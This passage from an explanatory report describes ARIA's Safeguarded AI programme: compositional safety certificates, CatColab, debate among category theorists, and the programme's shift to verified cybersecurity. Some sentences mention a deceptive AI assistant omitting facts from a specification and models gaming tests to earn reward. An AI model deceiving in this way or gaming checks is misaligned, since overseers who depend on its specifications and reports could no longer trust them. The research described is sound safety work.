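Then a machine that starts in a safe state stays safe for as long as its inputs satisfy α, and its outputs satisfy γ throughout.

The wiring needs a certificate too. The parts' guarantees, together with the joined system's assumptions about its environment, must imply every assumption of the parts. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee of the whole. If both conditions hold, the joined system is certified without a search of its combined states. For ten parts with a hundred states each, this can mean checking a thousand states instead of 10²⁰ combinations.

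The two cash machines fail the wiring check, because neither guarantees to leave the balance alone while the other is working.

Two parts can rely on each other without making the argument circular, because a Moore machine's output depends only on its present state. If every part is safe now, every output satisfies its guarantee now, so every input is acceptable and every part will be safe at the next step.

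Capucci and Myers have another rule for maps, which lets a detailed model inherit a simple model's certificate if a map shows that the detailed model follows the simple one step for step. For example, if a model with only the states "cold", "warm" and "hot" never reaches "hot", neither does a detailed thermal model that maps onto it. For differential equations, the map has to agree with the dynamics exactly, which is a strict requirement because most simplified models in engineering are approximations.

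Their main theorem gives conditions under which both rules hold for other kinds of system. A mathematician must first specify the states, the actions available after each observation, and how a state can change. The mathematician then defines what counts as a condition on states, observations and actions, so that every map carries conditions on its target back to conditions on its source. If the two specifications fit together as the theorem requires, the certified systems form a DOTS theory of their own, lying over the uncertified one, and both rules follow.

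This spares mathematicians from proving the rules again for each new kind of system. It does not help engineers find φ, α and γ, which is often the hard part, and Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to later work. The theorem concerns safety conditions on states, such as "the tank never overflows". Each certificate still covers only the model of a part.

### Two stable parts in a loop

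As an illustration, take two quantities that influence each other:

x₁' = −2x₁ + c·x₂

x₂' = −3x₂ + c·x₁

A prime means a rate of change, and c is the coupling strength. When c = 0, both quantities decay to zero.

Suppose c = 1 and each part assumes that the other stays between −1 and 1. When x₁ reaches 1, its rate of change is −2 + x₂, which is at most −1, so x₁ decreases. When x₂ reaches 1, its rate of change is at most −2, so it decreases too. The same argument holds at −1 with the signs reversed. Each part guarantees what the other assumes, so neither x₁ nor x₂ ever leaves this range.

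Now let c = 3. At the corner where both quantities equal 1, the rate of change of x₁ is −2 + 3 = 1, and the pair leaves the box. Changing the box's proportions does not help. If the box allows x₁ up to r₁ and x₂ up to r₂, the parts need 2r₁ ≥ 3r₂ and 3r₂ ≥ 3r₁, and no positive numbers satisfy both.

The pair is unstable because the determinant of its equations, 6 − c², is −3. Almost any small disturbance eventually grows, doubling about every 1.3 units of time, although each part still settles when left alone. A suitable box exists exactly when c² ≤ 6, a condition on the coupling that can't be found by studying the parts separately.

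### Lyapunov functions

A box shows that the pair stays within bounds, but not that it comes to rest. To show that it does, control engineers use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the resting state and falls as the system settles. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) explains that this method proves stability without solving the equations of motion. Ammann calls Lyapunov functions "the canonical example" of a certificate in the revised programme thesis of May 2026.

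An open system needs a version that allows for its input, a. For a Lyapunov function φ, Capucci and Myers use the condition

φ' ≤ α(a) − κ(φ)

Here α(a) limits how hard the input can push the system away from rest. The restoring term κ(φ) is zero at rest, increases with φ and has no upper limit. A steady push can therefore move the system only a limited distance from rest, and the system settles back to rest once the push stops.

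When an engineer connects several such systems, some of the pushing on each comes from the others. Capucci and Myers add the Lyapunov functions together and use part of the restoring term, which they call the slack, to offset these internal pushes. The combined system remains stable under two conditions. The assumption about the outside must depend only on the outside input, not on what the system itself is doing. The restoring term left after subtracting the slack must start from zero, keep increasing and have no upper limit.

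In the illustration with c = 1, take φ₁ = x₁² and φ₂ = x₂². A little algebra gives

φ₁' ≤ −φ₁ + φ₂/3

φ₂' ≤ −φ₂ + φ₁/5

Let φ be the sum of the two. The internal pushes add up to at most φ/3, so φ' ≤ −φ + φ/3 = −(2/3)φ. The pair settles because the slack uses at most a third of the restoring term.

For other values of c the pushes are c² times as large, so this calculation works only when c² is below 3. It fails at c = 2, even though the pair does settle, which a direct calculation on the whole pair with the same φ proves. Working part by part can miss such cases because each inequality only summarizes how one part responds and leaves out details that a calculation on the whole can use. A certificate obtained this way is valid, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the system is unstable.

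This stability result is not a case of the main theorem. Capucci and Myers explain that their general method does not cover Lyapunov functions, so they construct the algebra for them separately. Their worked example, in which one stable system feeds another in a chain, recovers a known result in control theory. The slack condition matters more in loops like the one above.

The result is also limited to differential equations with no randomness. The general framework includes decision processes with random outcomes, but Capucci and Myers leave most of the work on these for later, along with requirements on whole histories, such as that every alarm eventually gets a response. For these they hope to use supermartingales, the kind of function used to bound the chance of the water tank overflowing. A gatekeeper would need that extension for its limits on the probability of harm.

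### CatColab

Few of the people who understand epidemics or power grids can read a paper on double categories, so Topos has been building software for them called CatColab. *Introducing CatColab* (Topos Institute, 2024) announced it in October 2024 as a tool for "making models of the world together". Patterson (2024) wrote in *CatColab* that the aim was to make category-theoretic modelling languages usable by people with no training in category theory, or in mathematics generally.

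In CatColab, a user opens a notebook in a web browser and chooses a "logic", a modelling language for a particular purpose, such as describing databases, biochemical networks or Petri nets. The user then adds formal statements in that language, with ordinary text between them. Topos Institute's *CatColab* stresses that the program keeps the model strictly separate from anything derived from it, such as a graph or a simulation. The model is a mathematical object that other programs can analyse too, so the 2023 complaint that a model often *is* its software does not apply.

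Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) added a way to build models out of other models. Its example starts with a diagram in which prey have a positive influence on predators and predators have a negative influence on prey. The user imports this diagram twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, then marks the rabbits, which are prey in the first copy and predators in the second, as the same. In that release, composition worked only for the simpler logics, known as discrete theories. Topos still lists combining models written in different logics as a future feature.

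One program can host many languages because a small double category defines each of them. In *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, Patterson (2026) proposed such a double category for differential equations. It has a type called State and a type of arrow called Contribution, which runs from a list of states to a single state. For example, a contribution from "susceptible, infected" to "infected" represents a term k·S·I in the rate of change of I. Users can combine these arrows to write any system of differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides. Merging variables in two such models has the same effect as sharing those variables between the equations.

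Patterson made the proposal because neither general differential equations nor stock-and-flow diagrams with arbitrary rates fit CatColab's existing design. That is a serious gap in a tool for world models, since many engineering models have one of these forms.

The double categories in CatColab also differ from those in DOTS. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) points out that CatColab uses them to define languages, while Libkind and Myers use them to join and compare systems. CatColab is therefore not simply a software implementation of DOTS, although both come from the same institute and use related mathematics.

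CatColab checks that a model obeys the rules of its logic. For Petri nets, version 0.4 can also check whether a system can reach certain states from a given starting state. If the SIR net starts with two susceptible people and one infected, it can reach a state with three infected people but never one with four, because neither infection nor recovery changes the total number of people. This is a guarantee about the net, but it doesn't show how likely the three infections are. The program can also simulate the epidemic, with or without randomness, but a simulation is only a test. None of the analyses that Topos describes attaches a safety certificate to a model or carries one through a composition.

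In February 2025 ARIA opened a call for the tooling strand, seeking a working implementation of the modelling language that its theory teams were developing (ARIA, 2025). According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), the work was to include type checking, proof checking and version control. The call closed on 9 April and offered £14.2 million for an expected three to six teams. Teams building the core software would have 27 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. That August, Baez wrote in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that ARIA largely funded Topos's British branch, which was demonstrating CatColab to the rest of the programme.

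By May 2026 ARIA's requirements had grown. Ammann's revised programme thesis describes a store that can refuse any change without a proof and keeps each certificate beside the model it certifies. Capucci and Myers's composition rule would suit such a store. An engineer who replaced one component but kept its assumption and guarantee the same would have to certify only the new component, because the proofs for the other parts and the wiring would still hold.

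## August 2025 to December 2026: public debate and the turn to cybersecurity

In August 2025, about 50 category theorists and software engineers met in Bristol to work on Safeguarded AI. John Baez stayed away, although some of the attendees were using mathematics he had helped invent. His post about the meeting, *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, started a public argument about whether category theorists should do this work.

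### The argument about taking part

Baez described the plan as a mathematical box that could contain a powerful genie. He had always preferred to avoid work connected with AI, and he thought the project might make AI better or might have various bad effects. Colin Rust, a reader, replied that any safety technique may also make AI more capable, and that training on human feedback is an often-cited example. But he thought someone who aims at safety is more likely to promote it than someone who aims at capability.

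Baez agreed with that, and was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on safety instead of on more powerful AI. But they had other choices, such as developing measures of biodiversity or, as he was doing, mathematics for epidemiological software. Even this choice does not keep the mathematics out of AI. Baez's work on joining open systems along their interfaces, which his team used to model epidemics, also helped inspire Libkind and Myers's DOTS. He was therefore wavering between doing powerful applied mathematics while nudging it towards good uses, and avoiding it altogether. He could happily work on the mathematics of music, but doing only that felt like shirking his responsibility.

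Matteo Capucci, who was working on the programme, answered that mathematicians work too abstractly to rule out harmful uses. He said that retreating from applications would waste the privilege and resources society had given them, so the best they could do was encourage good applications and be politically active. He called the work "next-gen control theory", intended to use machine learning to run safety-critical processes such as balancing an electricity grid, which human experts still mostly do. Most of the ingredients already existed, including model checking, program verification and the theory of composition that Baez had developed with Courser, but using them all at once was new.

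This is a good description of the work on assumptions and guarantees that Capucci and Myers later published. If it also describes the whole project, the project is less dangerous than Baez feared, but it also does less to address the risk Dalrymple designed it for.

A commenter called Alex had a more technical worry, that the programme seemed to accept neural networks as black boxes and filter their outputs through a world model. Because networks can be deceptive, Alex wanted a theory of what happens inside them. Baez replied that Dalrymple was wisely agnostic about how powerful AI would work, because he was designing the box, not the genie. Dalrymple had said in an interview that he was aiming at a middle period, when AI systems would be too powerful to release, or even to talk to, but not too clever to contain. People would use a contained system to develop special-purpose agents, each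 with a safety guarantee for a particular setting.

Baez's answer is good enough for the proofs, since a deceptive network cannot get a false proof past a sound checker. But in Dalrymple's plan AI also helps write the world model and the specification, and a checker can't detect omissions from either. In the example of the two car sensors, a deceptive assistant would only have to leave out the fog. Human reviewers would have to notice the omission, and a theory of what goes on inside the network might help them.

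Baez later described the project's scope more narrowly. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, a user called Moby-Dick (2026) asked a forum of category theorists who was applying their subject to alignment. Baez pointed to Safeguarded AI but added that it was "not exactly about 'AI alignment'". He said it was about telling an AI system exactly what to do and checking that it had done exactly that.

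### The end of the machine-learning strand

Topos's British branch depended on ARIA's money, so a large change in the programme that autumn mattered a great deal to the institute.

ARIA had decided in *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (August 2024) to give all the machine-learning work to a single team. It funded a handful of groups to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, then invited applications for one £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. The winner had to be a non-profit organisation that would set an example in governance and security.

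ARIA never awarded the grant. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, showed the same trend. He now expected that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would arrive soon without ARIA's help. When he told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop. Dalrymple had not realised they could do so this close to the deadline.

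He wanted to put the effort into broader tools instead. The first plan had concentrated on controllers for physical systems such as power grids. The new one added software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people could audit, and more informal kinds of knowledge. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along dedicated wires, but many now send them over the internet, where an attacker may reach them.

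Dalrymple was right that by the end of 2025 there was little point in giving a new organisation a grant to train specialised models if general models were about to overtake them. But the grant had come with conditions on governance and security, and ARIA cannot impose those on the companies that will now supply the models.

ARIA also intends to release its tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on them. A model that writes ordinary code can earn a reward by passing the tests without solving the problem. A proof has to cover every case, which makes this kind of cheating much harder but still possible, as the cash machine that refuses every withdrawal shows. Dalrymple called the arrangement "a win-win", because better models would make the tools more valuable. The same training would also make the models better programmers and mathematicians for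 any purpose, which is a clear case of what Rust described.

### Fewer theories of systems

A week before that interview appeared, 60 people from the programme met in Edinburgh. Baez, who was still not taking part, reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on his blog Azimuth, that Dalrymple had changed the plan for the theory as well. Many teams had been designing their own formal languages, and Myers was supposed to integrate them all, which Baez thought would be a huge job. Dalrymple had since kept only a few teams on the main project, leaving the others free to do whatever they wanted.

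According to Baez, the main project would have three parts. Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would build a "categorical core", software that lets people program with the concepts of category theory. Myers would continue working on DOTS. Other researchers would work on examples; Jade Master, for instance, was to build coloured Petri nets, whose tokens carry data. By September 2026 Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" explaining how everything fitted together.

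DOTS, Myers's framework, already had a special place in the programme. In February 2025 David Corfield, a philosopher with his own ARIA grant, told an audience that DOTS was "at the centre of our approach" (*Category-theoretic systems theory*, Corfield 2025). Until the Edinburgh meeting, though, the framework had needed the agreement of teams with rival starting points. Narrowing the project made it far more likely that somebody would finish a usable definition, but it also removed some of the people best placed to find flaws in that definition.

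When ARIA announced a change of leadership in 2026, it said that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. This is compatible with Baez's account, because ARIA was describing the effects of the new appointment, months after Edinburgh, and a team can keep its contract while losing its place in the joint design. Baez had also apologised in advance for any errors, since he was reporting conversations from outside the project.

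The list of teams does not settle the matter either. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, including one at Edinburgh called "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI". At least eleven were still active, including those of Myers, Capucci and Corfield. That is more than "a few", so some of the active teams were presumably working outside the main project by then. Master, whom Baez had named as a continuing contributor, had co-led one of the closed projects, so "closed" may mean only that a contract had reached its scheduled end.

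### The handover and the second thesis

Dalrymple stepped down as programme director in spring 2026, after almost three years, and became its technical advisor. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him. ARIA presented the change as normal in *Term-limited by design* (2026). Its directors usually serve for three years, and it expects programmes to continue after their founders leave.

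In May Ammann published a new programme thesis. Under the first, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper, a system that would check other AI agents' actions. Ammann kept the first aim but in practice gave up the second. She wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

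The thesis says little about why agreement had become less likely, but ARIA had given a reason earlier in the year, when it dropped a planned call for applications in energy, medicine and similar fields. The plan had depended on the possibility that the most dangerous AI systems would not become openly available, and ARIA now believed they would. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems placed behind it. If an attacker can get a capable model elsewhere, gatekeepers at other companies do not make a water company safer, but software that the attacker cannot break into does.

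Parts of the original design remain. Ammann still describes a controller with a monitor and a cautious backup, certified together, and still wants proven limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The programme now presents these as possible later applications, no longer as the way the world should deploy powerful AI. This makes the programme much more achievable and removes the claims that critics had found hardest to believe in 2024, but it also leaves more risks for others to address. Secure software would not stop an AI system from manipulating voters, which a gatekeeper was supposed to prevent, at least in principle.

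Ammann also accepted part of Alex's worry. The approach does not require blind trust in AI, but she wrote that how much AI can help people "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". As AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust has to rest on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the tooling strand aims to help people find hidden assumptions and overlooked cases.

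The theory still rests on what Ammann calls a bet on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". Engineers already describe systems with many kinds of diagram, including circuits, Petri nets and the syntax trees that represent programs. Each kind relates objects according to fixed rules, so Ammann is betting that one mathematical foundation can cover them all, letting specialists use their own modelling languages and still join their models together. The foundation has to handle much the same mix of systems and uncertainties that Dalrymple and Lynch listed in 2023. The reading list includes CatColab, Capucci and Myers's paper, and an introduction to applied category theory by Topos's founders, Fong and Spivak.

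Ammann compares the most ambitious form of the goal to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which treats data as tables and led to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The comparison shows how much remains to be done. Codd's model succeeded with one simple structure and a few operations on it. Although circuits and Petri nets are both diagrams, someone still has to define what a circuit joined to a Petri net means before a proof can use that definition.

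The 300-page account was supposed to explain such things, but it does not seem to have come out. The Topos Institute's list of posts up to 24 September 2026 includes no announcement of it, though it shows a new version of CatColab in June and a September post about modelling with language models. Parts of the theory have continued to appear separately. Myers co-wrote *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which gives a neater description of how DOTS attaches systems to their interfaces.

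At a Topos seminar on 27 August, Nachmany (2026) showed in *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* how to put certificates into the framework. The example was a small machine whose states are a person's activities, such as drinking coffee or working on the talk, and whose inputs move the person from one activity to another. Nachmany wanted to write the claim that an input z leaves some state unchanged, "there is an x with z(x) = x", in a formal logic attached to the machine. This is harder than checking the claim by looking at a picture of the machine and writing a note beside it.

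A hyperdoctrine is a structure that makes this possible. For each list of variables, such as a state and an input, it supplies the statements one can make about them, along with rules for how a statement changes when one variable replaces another. Nachmany's construction so far covered a logic with "and", "there exists" and equality, and a colleague was working on stronger logics. The next steps included worked examples for particular machines, with a demonstration that each formal certificate holds exactly when the machine has the property. Nachmany also called for literature explaining the procedure in full, which researchers at the institute still lacked a month before the large account was due.

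Other researchers started from examples. A notebook written for the programme and hosted by Ink & Switch, a research lab, develops a kind of Petri net that can represent chance and continuous change as well as separate events. It applies this to a gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory, which are realistic cases of the mixed systems that Dalrymple and Lynch had in mind. The notebook's purpose is to represent these systems, which is necessary before anyone can prove them safe.

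### Cybersecurity

On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The argument for starting with software is that it is unusually easy to model. An attack that only sends data to a program works by driving it into a state its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify every permitted behaviour and prove that the program stays within it, such an attack has no unintended state to exploit.

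The main obstacle to verifying software has been the labour it takes. Engineers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, or roughly one line per person per day. AI can now do much of the search for proofs. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general-purpose models that are now more than a year old wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Verified software has also withstood expert attackers. In HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran between 2012 and 2017, they failed to break verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

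In June, Ammann made the case to a general audience in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters. She argued that AI that finds software bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install each repair on systems that can't easily be switched off. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs, so they don't have to be repaired one at a time. Her example was zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite it in the proof language Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

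That result is impressive, and it also shows why the choice of specification matters. The theorem covers only files that the compressor produced, but an attacker would be more likely to send a damaged file that no compressor made. Guaranteeing that the decompressor handles such files safely requires another specification and proof. Ammann acknowledged the general problem, writing that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

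ARIA tests the proofs' assumptions by attacking the software. Each team works in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent group to try to break it, and one week to study the results and choose the next target. This division of labour is sensible because the proof deals with every case that the specification covers, while the attackers look for cases it left out. The call does not cover some dangers, such as employees who give away passwords, wrongly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

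ARIA had expected to choose three to six teams to build software. By October it was backing eight research projects with £22 million. ARIA says their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call remains open, and Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October as the next cut-off for proposals.

ARIA's summary of the eight projects mentions neither Topos nor DOTS. A team with eight weeks to verify a component has little reason to wait for a new theory of systems. Ammann had also invited applicants to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on", which leaves them free to use established proof languages such as Lean. The new thesis assigns long-term bets on theory and infrastructure to the tooling strand, while the applications strand pushes current methods as far as they will go.

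The theory would become more useful when someone connects verified components. A firewall might come with a proof that it passes on only messages from an authorised control room. The pump controller behind it might be proven safe only if no message sets the pressure above a certain limit. Even if both proofs are valid, the pump could burst if an authorised operator mistypes a number. Capucci and Myers's rule requires the firewall's guarantee to imply the controller's assumption. This check would fail until someone added a pressure limit to the firewall or the controller. The cybersecurity projects are due to finish by the end of November 2027 and the whole programme a month later, so Topos has about a year to get this kind of reasoning into tools those teams could use.
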